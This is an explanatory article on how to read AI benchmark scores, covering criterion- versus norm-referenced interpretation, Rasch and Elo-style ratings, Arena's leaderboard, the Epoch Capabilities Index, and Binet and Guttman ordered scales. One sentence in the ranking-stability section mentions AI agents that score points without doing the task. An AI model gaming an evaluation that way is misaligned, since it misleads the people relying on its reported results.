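# Interpreting AI benchmark scores: defined competence levels versus relative rankings

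## What does a benchmark score tell you, and compared with what?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models to measure what they can do. Each question or task is an item, and the score is usually the share of items that a model gets right. Developers and buyers use these scores to choose between models, track progress, and judge whether a system is fit for a particular job. In psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, there are two main ways to read a test result. A norm-referenced reading gives the test-taker's position within a group of test-takers. A criterion-referenced reading describes what the test-taker can do in a defined domain of tasks, regardless of who else took the test.

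Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly. Someone reporting the result could write that it got 80% of this test right, that it came third among twelve models, or that it can do tasks of type X but not type Y. All three claims might be true of the same answers, but they need different evidence.

The bare percentage is the safest claim, because it covers only these 100 items and is true if the scoring was correct. But hardly anyone cares about those 100 items in particular. The figure extends to a wider domain, such as all the algebra problems in a school syllabus, only if the test's authors picked items that represent that domain. If they drew the 100 at random from a very large pool, sampling error puts the model's success rate on the whole pool between about 72% and 88%, with 95% confidence. Nobody can calculate that range if they just used whatever items were available.

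A model's rank of third out of twelve is accurate if all twelve models faced the same items under the same conditions, but it depends on which other models were included. With the same answers, the model would rank first if the two leaders were removed and thirteenth if ten stronger models were added.

The claim about X and Y requires the most evidence. Someone has to sort the test items into types beforehand, with enough items of each type, and the model has to succeed on one type and fail on the other. Suppose the test has 80 items of type X and 20 of type Y. A model that passes every X item and fails every Y item scores 80. So does a model that passes 64 X items and 16 Y items, which is 80% of each type. Only the item-by-item results distinguish the two models.

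### Where the two readings come from

For most of the twentieth century, testers mainly wanted to compare people. Early large-scale testing in the military and industry served to select personnel (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025, *The History of Educational Measurement*), so it focused on differences between individuals. Schools adopted the same outlook. Most of the century's well-known tests were norm-referenced as an unofficial rule (Zenisky, O'Donnell and Hambleton, 2025, *Reporting Scores and Other Results*).

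Robert Glaser, the psychologist who popularized the alternative, began in that tradition. During the Second World War he tested bomber-crew trainees and interpreted each trainee's score by comparing it with the scores of earlier trainees, the norm group. W. James Popham, an education researcher who recounts this in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), notes that the method worked well. The military had a limited number of openings and wanted the highest scorers, and the norm group's scores were spread widely enough to identify them.

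The trouble came after the war, when Glaser took up programmed instruction. Students worked through material in small steps, with immediate feedback, and had to get each step right before moving on. Developers kept revising the material until nearly every student reached the objective. The students had learned a great deal, but their scores bunched near the top of the scale, so their percentiles were almost meaningless and did not show how much they had learned.

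Glaser published his answer in *American Psychologist* in 1963, a year after he and David Klaus first used the term "criterion-referenced" in a book chapter. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) quotes the article at length. Glaser pictured achievement as a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, with specific behaviours marking points along it. Placing a student on the continuum means identifying which of those behaviours the student can and cannot produce, "independent of reference to the performance of others".

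Today's definitions are close to that. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a criterion-referenced interpretation by its relation to a defined domain, and a norm-referenced one by comparison with the distribution of performance in a specified reference population. NCME has a separate term, "user norms", for statistics on a group that doesn't represent a well-defined population, such as everyone who took the test in a certain period. The twelve models in the example are probably such a group.

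The word "criterion" has caused a lot of confusion because many people take it to mean the pass mark. Popham and Husek contributed to this mistake in 1969, when they wrote that criterion-referenced measures ascertain a person's "status with respect to some criterion, i.e., performance standard". Glass traces the confusion from there to 1976, by which time four of the five papers at a symposium on criterion-referenced testing were about where to put the cut-off. Glaser told Glass that he had meant "criterion" in the older psychometric sense of the actual behaviour that a test is supposed to reflect. Popham later conceded that both the 1963 article and his own paper with Husek had been ambiguous, and he firmly favoured interpreting "criterion" as the domain.

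In Popham's spelling example, a class spends a year on 250 hard words and then takes a test on a representative sample of them. The 250 words are the criterion. If a student spells 90% of the sample correctly, the best estimate is that they have mastered 90% of the 250 words. The school may then decide that 90% counts as proficient. This cut score is a separate decision, and a later section covers how people make it. If the school lowers the cut score to 80%, more students pass, but the number of words each student can spell stays the same.

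The same 90% might put the student at the 30th percentile, the 78th or the 98th, depending on how well the norm group spells. One test can therefore support both readings. ASCD's article applies the terms "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" only to the inference drawn from a score, not to the test itself. Popham imagines a school district that builds a test of three mathematical skills to see who has mastered them. After some years, without changing the test, the district compiles tables comparing each student with earlier ones. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) likewise lists both performance standards and relative standing as ways a testing programme can report scores.

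Criterion-referenced readings come in more than one form, and the difference will matter for AI. Harris and Stewart, whose 1971 definition Glass also quotes, wanted to use a sample of tasks from a well-defined population to estimate the percentage of the whole population that a student can do. On Glaser's continuum, a score is instead a location, meaning that the student can do the tasks up to that point but not those beyond it. A percentage is easier to obtain because the tasks don't have to be ordered.

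### Choosing the items

One test can be used both to rank test-takers and to describe their competence, but tests built for these two purposes tend to contain different items. An item that everyone passes or everyone fails is useless for ranking because it leaves the order unchanged. The useful items for ranking are those that strong test-takers pass and weak ones fail.

If all twelve models pass the same 60 items, a test-maker interested only in rank can delete those 60. The model that had 80 out of 100 now has 20 out of 40, or 50%, and a model that had 75 now has 15 out of 40, or 38%. The ranking stays the same. But if the deleted items were routine arithmetic, and routine arithmetic makes up 60% of the domain, the new percentages badly understate how much of the domain each model can handle. Someone measuring competence has to keep those items because they belong to the domain, even though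 every model passes them.

Cox and Vargas tested this on real items in 1966. They ranked the items by how well each separated high scorers from low scorers, and again by how much students improved on each between tests before and after teaching. The two rankings agreed only weakly. The usual procedure for building a ranking test would have thrown out some items that were good at detecting learning.

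Some proponents went further and argued that a criterion-referenced test needs no variation in its results at all. Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, called this an error because it judges items by the statistics of one sample. The objection seems right, within limits. Everyone in a class that has just finished a good course may pass an item, and the item is still informative if people who never took the course fail it. An item that nobody could fail, taught or untaught, gives no evidence about anyone's competence. This is a reason to try items out on a wide range of test-takers, not to delete an item because the twelve models now on the market all pass it.

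Deciding what belongs to the domain is harder than it looks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, criticizes benchmark authors for often assembling convenience samples of existing data instead of starting from a specification of the domain. A benchmark labelled "reasoning" may then contain only arithmetic word problems. Its scores can still give a sound ranking of models on those problems, but they can't support a claim about how well the models reason, because the test leaves out most of what reasoning covers. Under the professional testing standards quoted in *Norms and Standardized Scores*, anyone who designs scores for criterion-referenced interpretation should clearly explain the rationale.

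Even a narrow description of a skill can cover items of very different difficulty. Glass gives an example from a second-grade reading test, in which two items measured the same skill, recognising the letters "ir" in a word. Pupils heard a word and marked it on the page. In one item, 56% correctly chose "firm" over "form" and "farm", while in the other, 88% chose "girl" over "goal" and "grill". A report that a pupil can or cannot recognise "ir" would depend on which item the test-maker chose.

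### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Psychometricians deal with unequal items by giving each one a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, both as positions on the same scale. The gap between the two sets the chance of success. Item response theory, or IRT, is the family of statistical models that estimate both together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest of them, the Rasch model, uses this curve, where P is the probability of a correct answer and e is about 2.718:

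P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero, e^0 is 1, and P is 1/2. A test-taker one unit above the item has a chance of success of 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. The chance is 88% at two units above and 27% at one unit below. The curve never reaches 0 or 100%, so "can do" always means "succeeds with at least some stated probability".

The Rasch model assumes that this curve is equally steep for every item. Other IRT models multiply the gap between ability and difficulty by each item's own discrimination, a number that sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A test-taker one unit above the item succeeds 88% of the time if the discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.5. Makers of ranking tests most want high-discrimination items whose difficulty is close to the abilities of the people or models being ranked.

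On the Rasch curve, a model has an 80% chance of answering an item correctly when its ability is about 1.39 units above the item's difficulty. A model that scores 80% therefore has an ability of about −1.6 if every item on the test has a difficulty of −3, and about 4.4 if every item has a difficulty of +3. On the harder test, the first model would answer about one item in a hundred correctly.

Two tests can give nearly the same score but support different descriptions of what a model can do. Suppose a model of ability 0 takes a test with 80 items at difficulty −4 and 20 items at +4. It is expected to pass 98% of the easy items and 2% of the hard ones, so "can do X but not Y" is a fair description. Its expected total is about 79. Another model of ability 0 takes a test of 100 items at −1.39 and has an expected total of 80. It has a one-in-five chance of failing each item, so that test doesn't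 support a line between what the model can and cannot do.

The numbers on the scale have no meaning by themselves. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities the same. Readers can interpret an ability of 1.4 as a level of competence only if someone describes the items with difficulties around 1.4 and below. Without that description, they can still use abilities to rank models, as many reports do.

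### Performance and capability

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) distinguishes a system's performance from its capability. Performance is the result expected from the system on a given instance of a task, such as its average success rate over repeated attempts at one maze. Capability is the underlying property that accounts for the results, and an evaluator has to infer it.

An evaluator interested in performance runs an AI system through a set of mazes and reports the percentage solved. An evaluator interested in capability might report the largest maze the system solves reliably. Suppose it solves every maze up to 20 by 20 and none larger. It scores 80% on a set with 80 mazes within that limit and 20 larger ones, and 50% on a set divided evenly, but the largest maze it solves is 20 by 20 in both cases. Burden's main argument for reporting capabilities is that the result should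 not change when the mix of easy and hard instances does.

A raw percentage is still somewhat useful for comparing systems. A system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50% on the same test, but both may be poor if the items were trivial, or excellent if they were very hard. Two systems that each score 99% may differ a lot in ability, because the test had too few hard items to show the difference.

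The distinction between capability and performance doesn't exactly match the one between criterion-referenced and norm-referenced readings. "Solves 80% of the mazes in this defined collection" is criterion-referenced in Harris and Stewart's sense, but it is still a report of performance. Burden's maximum maze size is closer to Glaser's continuum. It still applies when the mix of mazes changes because it gives a location among ordered tasks.

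Inferring a capability from a score can also fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with very stable scores, where the ranking barely changes between runs. Its items, however, come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are the ones whose training data included that site. These models have memorised solutions, and the conclusion that they can code is false. Adding items from the same site would make the percentage more precise but would not improve the conclusion. The benchmark lacks validity, which in the modern view belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test alone.

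Burden accepts that capability is harder to measure. The evaluator must know what makes an instance demanding and how those demands affect success, then infer capability from results that depend on several capabilities at once. A later section covers the dispute over whether this inference recovers one real quantity. Burden also raises the more practical worry that a system such as the chess computer Deep Blue might beat the world champion yet lose to an amateur. A maximum level is informative only if success falls off as tasks get harder. If a system fails on scattered tasks that people find easy, a claim such as "solves mazes up to 20 by 20" is wrong, and an accurate report has to list the exceptions.

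## What can rankings and relative ratings say about a model?

A chess player's rating predicts how often that player will beat other rated players, but it doesn't describe what the player can do on the board. Public AI leaderboards borrowed this rating method. The best known is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which grew out of a UC Berkeley project in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the official ranking.

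### Turning votes into ratings

In chess's Elo system, the gap between two ratings sets the chance that one player beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and P is 1/(1 + 10^−0.25), or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. The formula is the Rasch curve in different units, with an opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty. One unit on the Rasch scale equals about 174 Elo points.

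Chess ratings change after every game. If the largest possible adjustment is 32 points, a favourite with a 64% chance of winning gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat. Updating after each game suits players whose strength changes over the years. A particular version of an AI model normally stays the same, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same curve but is fitted to all the votes at once to find the ratings that make those votes most likely.

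If three models have ratings of 1,200, 1,100 and 1,000, each of the top two should win 64% of its comparisons with the next one down. As on the Rasch scale, adding the same number to every rating changes none of the predictions, so no number of votes could distinguish these ratings from 6,200, 6,100 and 6,000. For the same reason, the ratings would not change if every model on Arena improved by the same amount. Arena multiplies its fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, which it calls "purely cosmetic".

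Ratings predict how often one model will beat another, and votes can contradict those predictions. If the first model beats the second 64% of the time, and the second beats the third 64% of the time, the first should beat the third 76% of the time. But voters might split evenly between the first and the third, for example because the third is unusually good at the kind of writing in which the first is weak. In that case, no set of three ratings fits all the results, and the published ratings can only approximate them.

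### Reading Arena's leaderboard

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models for everyday text chat, using 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a rating of 1,527, Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520, and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth with 1,502. On the Elo curve, the leader should win about 51% of its comparisons with the second model and 54% with the eighth, so the gap between first and eighth is much smaller than it sounds. The leader should lose about 22% of the time even to Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 1,305.

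Some of the ranks are also uncertain. Alongside each model's rank, Arena now publishes a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst place that the models' confidence intervals allow. In one version of the text leaderboard, the fourth model has a rating of 1,507, plus or minus 6, and a spread from third to tenth. Only the top two models have intervals entirely above its own, so it could be as high as third. About six lower-ranked models have intervals that overlap its own, and any of them might be better, which is why the spread extends to tenth.

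A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, but that answer, or both answers, may be wrong (a later section covers how often judges of such pairs err). Voters also respond to presentation. In 2024 Arena began to separate the effects of answer length and formatting from the effect of the model by adding terms for them to the Bradley-Terry fit. Arena reported that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The order changed without any new votes because style no longer counted as part of a model's quality. Whether it should count depends on what the reader wants from the ranking.

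Arena is still changing its method. Since March 2026 it has converted a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to its rating calculation to account for each bias.

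### The dispute over private testing

The main published criticism of Arena came in spring 2025 from researchers who objected to how companies were using it. Some companies had privately tested several unreleased variants and published only selected scores. Developers of proprietary models also received much more of Arena's data than developers of open ones, which allowed them to fit their models to the leaderboard. Arena had also retired many models without telling anyone, which made the rankings less reliable.

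Testing several variants of a model and publishing only the highest rating inflates the result, even when the variants are equally good. With around 1,000 votes, a rating on Arena has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If a company tests ten identical variants and publishes the highest rating, luck alone adds about 16 points on average. That is roughly the gap between first and third place in November 2026, which was 15 points.

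The variants may also really differ. LMArena published its ranking code in *Arena-Rank*, along with a top ten computed from votes released in July 2025. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was ninth, just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 161st and the public release of Llama 4 Maverick is 260th. The 2025 ranking did not adjust for style, which may explain part of the difference. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a simpler explanation in an interview quoted by Willison (2025): the released version had "no tuning for that at all", so it ranked lower.

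Arena defends private testing by arguing that AI companies try out many variants before a release anyway, and that doing so on Arena lets the public influence which one they release. Its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several variants, but they address some of the complaints. If a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A company that wants a model's score listed before the model's public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and reweights votes so that a model's score doesn't depend on how often the site showed it.

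These rules correct for luck better than for tuning. New votes should pull a lucky variant back towards its true rating, but they don't remove the advantage of a variant that Arena's voters do prefer. Arena also still gives companies the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models. Tuning doesn't make the rating worse at predicting which model Arena's visitors will prefer next month, since a model tuned to please them will keep pleasing them. But the rating is weaker evidence of how the model will do with other people and other work.

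### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds a relative scale from benchmark scores instead of votes. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few months or years before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers both old and new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

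expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The ECI applies the item response curve from the previous section to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each model has a capability, its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope corresponds to an item's discrimination.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI of abstract puzzles.

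| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models well if their capability scores are close to 145, but much stronger models score near 100% and much weaker ones near zero. WeirdML is less sensitive to differences between models but covers a wider range of capabilities.

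Epoch has only the scores to work from, so it estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by searching for values that make the observed scores likely. This gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. A later section considers whether these intervals capture the real uncertainty. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because a score near either end gives little information about where the model belongs on the scale.

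Many of the possible scores are missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the combinations. The method can still place the models on one scale because the sets of benchmarks they took overlap. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared if other models took both sets of tests, since those models' scores show how much harder one set is than the other.

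As with Elo, the scores don't determine where the scale starts. They don't determine the size of its units either, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves all the expected scores the same. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between them. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, which sets the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at zero, GPT-5's capability was 2.65.

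Epoch AI's *FAQ* is blunt about the consequence: "Absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves". Only comparisons between models have a meaning.

A model's ECI can change even when nobody has retested it. Suppose one of its best results is on a new benchmark that looks extremely hard because few models have done well on it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. If later results lower the estimated difficulty, the old result counts for less and the model's ECI falls. The anchors can also change a model's score. If new data shrink the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by a tenth, Epoch still fixes that gap at 20 points, so a model that was 10 points above GPT-5 is now about 11 points above it.

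In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among 198 models with an ECI of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since then. One point corresponds to about five percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, if the model scores near 50% there, and about two on one like WeirdML. The lead is also small compared with the usual uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, at 154, an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the intervals for the top two models are similarly wide, a one-point lead is weak evidence that Claude Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-5.5 Pro.

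Relating the numbers to familiar models or to tasks makes them more informative. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", because many researchers have used both models. By that measure, o1-mini was half a jump better than GPT-4. They admit that nobody can say what tasks a system two jumps beyond today's best could do. They also compared their scale with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A time horizon is more informative than a jump because it refers to tasks. A later section covers attempts to place people on the ECI scale itself.

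### A reference group that won't hold still

Burden argues that AI evaluation should rely less on norm-referenced measures because they need a stable population, and AI models don't form one. An IQ score is informative because it shows where a person stands in a very large group that changes slowly. People also share a biology, so what researchers learn from one sample usually applies to the next.

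It isn't clear what the equivalent group would be for AI. Burden asks whether training the same kind of model on the same data always produces similar systems, what happens when developers change the data or the design, and how later fine-tuning fits in. When he wrote in 2024, training a leading model was so expensive that only a few existed at each scale, and developers moved to a larger scale before anyone could learn how much models of the same size varied. He concludes that unless a stable population emerges, evaluators should shift towards fixed, criterion-referenced standards.

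There are now many models to compare, but Arena's 427 entries aren't much like a sample from a population. In November 2026, three companies hold all of the top 15 places, and Anthropic alone holds eight, some of them for the same model at different settings. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks ahead of 98% of the other models on the full list, but only half of the others in the top 15. Nothing about AI models in general makes either list the natural norm group.

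Comparing ratings over time causes the same problem. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) shows a Google model in first place in December 2025 with a rating of 1,491. Less than a year later, that rating would put a model around fifteenth. The scale may also have shifted, so a 1,491 from one year may not be equivalent to a 1,491 from the next.

Burden's argument is strongest against percentiles and claims that a model is good "for an AI", and weaker against comparisons between two named models. Someone choosing between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 can use the result of their direct comparisons whatever other models exist, though that result still depends on the prompts and the voters.

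Burden also concedes that fixed standards are difficult to set, because they require a much better understanding of the property being measured. Popham's school could list its 250 spelling words, but nobody has a comparable list for intelligence or for many of the narrower abilities that evaluators care about. To rank two models on such a property, an evaluator needs only tasks on which the better model tends to do better, whereas defining a sufficient level requires a theory of what the tasks demand and which of them matter. Norm-referencing is still inadequate where someone needs to know whether a system is good enough, but ranks are common because they are often all that anyone knows how to produce.

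### When the order survives and the level doesn't

A fixed test can no longer separate the best models once they get almost everything right, but comparing two answers still works as long as judges can see a difference. The ECI has no maximum either, because Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models approach full marks on the old ones. Ho and colleagues note that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 is much the better model, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. A scale that links the tests can rank all four. It can also show changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before, and this finding doesn't depend on the numbers Epoch gave its anchors.

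Models' rankings can also be more stable than their scores. The classic evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard benchmarks that researchers had used for years to compare models, and tested existing models on the new images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, as Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate*.

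Suppose one of those models had scored 75% on the old test. A buyer who needed at least 70% would have accepted it, but it would have scored between 61% and 64% on the new images. A buyer who wanted the most accurate model would have chosen the same one with either test. Koyejo describes a benchmark like this as a bad thermometer and a good compass, meaning that it ranks models reliably even though their exact scores don't carry over to new data.

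Arena's ratings are a milder example. About a quarter of the votes for its leading models are ties, which count as evidence that the two models are equal and so bring the ratings closer together. When Arena leaves out ties, the top rating rises from 1,526 to 1,550, but the top eight models appear to stay in the same order.

Rankings don't always carry over to a new test. The new ImageNet test was a harder set of images of the same kind, and it lowered every model's score by a similar amount. The order can change when something affects some models' scores much more than others'. Suppose model A scores 80% on an old test and model B scores 77%. If both lose 12 points on a new one, A is still ahead. But if A's developer had trained it heavily on problems like those in the old test, A might lose 18 points while B loses 12, and B would lead by 65% to 62%. Koyejo cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo,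 Dorner and Hardt on this kind of uneven preparation, which needn't involve cheating. AI agents that score points without doing the task can also distort a ranking, and so can faulty test items.

Models' order can also differ between kinds of work. Ho and colleagues compared models' benchmark scores with the scores they predicted from each model's single capability number. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The ECI averages over such differences, so a company that wants a coding model should look at the order on coding tasks. Epoch also says that specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

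Any single test eventually saturates, meaning the leading models score so close to the maximum that their order is no longer reliable. Koyejo cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues, which found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. If ten models all score between 97% and 99% on a test of 200 items, they differ by at most four items, and a few wrong entries in the answer key could decide which model comes first.

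## How does an ordered series of questions locate a level of competence?

A ranking shows which of two models is better, but not which tasks either of them can do. An examiner can find that out by arranging tasks from easy to hard and looking for the point where the test-taker begins to fail. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first widely used test of this kind in Paris, where the authorities had decided in 1904 to identify schoolchildren who needed special teaching.

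*New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) describes a series of tests of increasing difficulty, in which each group of tests corresponds to a mental level. Binet called the series a classification, or hierarchy, that could serve as a measure for practical purposes, though he didn't think it measured intelligence the way a ruler measures length.

### Binet and Simon's age levels

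The final version of the Binet-Simon scale, from 1911, has groups of tasks for ages three to fifteen and for adults, usually five tasks to a group. *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (Binet and Simon, 1913) places repeating two digits at age three, three digits at four, five at eight and seven at fifteen. One task can also separate several levels. In one, an examiner shows a child a picture of a man and a boy with a wagon. Three-year-olds name things in it, such as "a man", seven-year-olds describe what the man and boy are doing, and older children interpret the scene, for example as people moving out without paying the rent.

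The examiner starts with the tasks for the child's own age, goes back to easier ones if the child does badly, and then tries harder ones. Under the 1911 scoring rule, the examiner finds the age up to which the child passes every task and adds a fifth of a year for each harder task the child passes. In Binet's example, an eight-year-old passes all the six-year tasks, two for age seven, three for age eight, two for age nine and one for age ten. The child's level is therefore six years plus eight fifths of a year, or 7.6 years. Binet warned against putting much trust in the decimal, which varied from one examination to the next.

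Starting partway up saves time, but the examiner has to assume that the child would have passed the easier tasks. Binet made the same assumption in his statistics. Of 42 eight-year-olds, only ten tried to repeat five digits, a task then assigned to age seven, and five of them failed. Binet assumed that the other 32 would have passed, so he reported a failure rate of 12% instead of the 50% among those who tried.

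Many later tests turned this practice into two fixed rules. After a few passes in a row, the examiner credits the test-taker with every easier item. After a set number of failures in a row, the examiner stops and counts every harder item as a failure.

Binet and Simon ordered their tasks by children's results. According to the translator's preface to their manual, they tested ten average pupils at each of the younger ages and fifteen at each of the older ones. They assigned a task to the age at which most children passed it. They said they would never have guessed how many years a child needs to get from repeating three digits to repeating five.

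"The level of an eight-year-old" is therefore partly criterion-referenced, because it refers to a list of tasks, and partly norm-referenced, because the performance of Parisian schoolchildren determined which tasks are on the list. Most of the children came from ordinary or poor districts. When the head of a school in the richest part of Paris tested seven or eight of his pupils, some were four or five years ahead. If Binet had used those pupils as the norm group, he would have assigned the same tasks to lower ages.

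### Guttman's cumulative scale

In the 1940s the social scientist Louis Guttman set a strict requirement for ordered items. On a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier item. Ten items allow 1,024 patterns of passes and failures, but only 11 meet the requirement, one for each total from 0 to 10. If the order holds, a total of 5 means that the test-taker passed the five easiest items and failed the rest.

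Suppose a model's results, from the easiest item to the hardest, are 1111010000, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure. The total is 5. In a perfectly ordered series, a model with that total would pass the five easiest items, giving 1111100000. The two rows differ at the fifth and sixth items, so the total correctly predicts eight of the ten results. The row's reproducibility is 1 − 2/10, or 0.80, which is below the usual standard of at least 0.90.

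That standard applies to a whole table of results, and one row can't show whether a set of items forms a scale. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) gives the formula for reproducibility as one minus the ratio of errors to responses across all test-takers. Researchers disagree about what to count as an error. One rule counts the fewest changes needed to reach any ideal row. The model has made one error under this rule, because changing only its sixth response would produce 1111000000, an ideal row with a different total. Its reproducibility is then 0.90.

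A high coefficient can also be less impressive than it looks. In *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching example from California State University, Northridge, ten people answer five agree-or-disagree questions. Their 50 answers contain 5 errors, so the coefficient is 0.90. But guessing the more common answer to each question would already be right 60% of the time. The scale removes 30 of the remaining 40 percentage points of error, which gives a second coefficient, called scalability, of 0.75. If 95% of test-takers pass each item, the same guessing is right 95% of the time, and the order of the items adds almost nothing to the accuracy.

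Linacre simulated test results in which the items had a true order but test-takers sometimes slipped. Reproducibility depended on how widely test-takers' abilities and item difficulties were spread, but hardly on the number of items or people. It reached 0.90 only if the test-takers differed a lot. He concluded that reproducibility coefficients are of little use for judging the quality of data.

They also don't reflect how far out of order an error is. A model with the row 0111110000 fails the easiest item and passes the next five. It has the same total as the first model and differs from the ideal row in two places, so its reproducibility is also 0.80. But its failure is more surprising, because nearly everyone can do the easiest item, whereas the item the first model failed is just below its apparent limit.

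### From a strict order to probabilities

The Rasch model, introduced earlier, treats these two rows very differently. Linacre calls it a stochastic version of Guttman's scale, meaning that the order of the items sets the chances of success and failure without fixing the results. (A later section covers the larger claims that some psychometricians make for it.)

Suppose the ten items are one unit apart in difficulty, from −4.5 to 4.5. A total of 5 then corresponds to an ability of 0. A model of that ability has a 20% chance of producing the ideal row 1111100000 and a 7.5% chance of producing 1111010000. It has only a 0.14% chance, or about one in 700, of producing 0111110000, where it fails the easiest item and passes the next five. So even when the items are in the right order, a model will often produce a row that Guttman would count as imperfect.

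In the Rasch model, every row with the same total gets the same ability estimate, so the estimate doesn't distinguish the two imperfect rows, which both get 0. An analyst has to check separately whether each test-taker's pattern of answers is plausible.

A Wright map, which takes its name from the psychometrician Benjamin Wright, shows items and test-takers on one line. This is part of the map for the example, with the model's chance of passing each item added:

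| Position on the scale | Test-taker | Item | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | | 7 | 18% |
| 0.5 | | 6 | 38% |
| 0 | the model | | |
| −0.5 | | 5 | 62% |
| −1.5 | | 4 | 82% |
| −2.5 | | 3 | 92% |
| −3.5 | | 2 | 97% |
| −4.5 | | 1 | 99% |

Which items this model "can do" depends on the success rate the reader chooses. At 50% it can do the first five items, at 80% the first four, and at 95% only the first two. People who set pass marks also have to choose a success rate, as a later section explains.

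*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses Wright maps to analyse language models' results on ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write, check and repair formal proofs. Its statistical model lets discrimination differ between items, which makes an order harder to read from a map. Suppose item A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, while item B has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 0.5. A language model of ability 2 passes A 98% of the time and B 68% of the time. A language model of ability −1 passes A 12% of the time and B 32% of the time. Although A is lower on the map, the weaker model is more likely to pass B.

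### Letting the computer choose the next item

Binet's examiner already adapted the test to the child by moving up or down the age levels. In computerized adaptive testing, a program adapts the test after every answer. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The program picks the item that would give the most information at its current estimate of the test-taker's ability, records the answer, updates the estimate and picks again. It stops when the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate, falls below a set limit.

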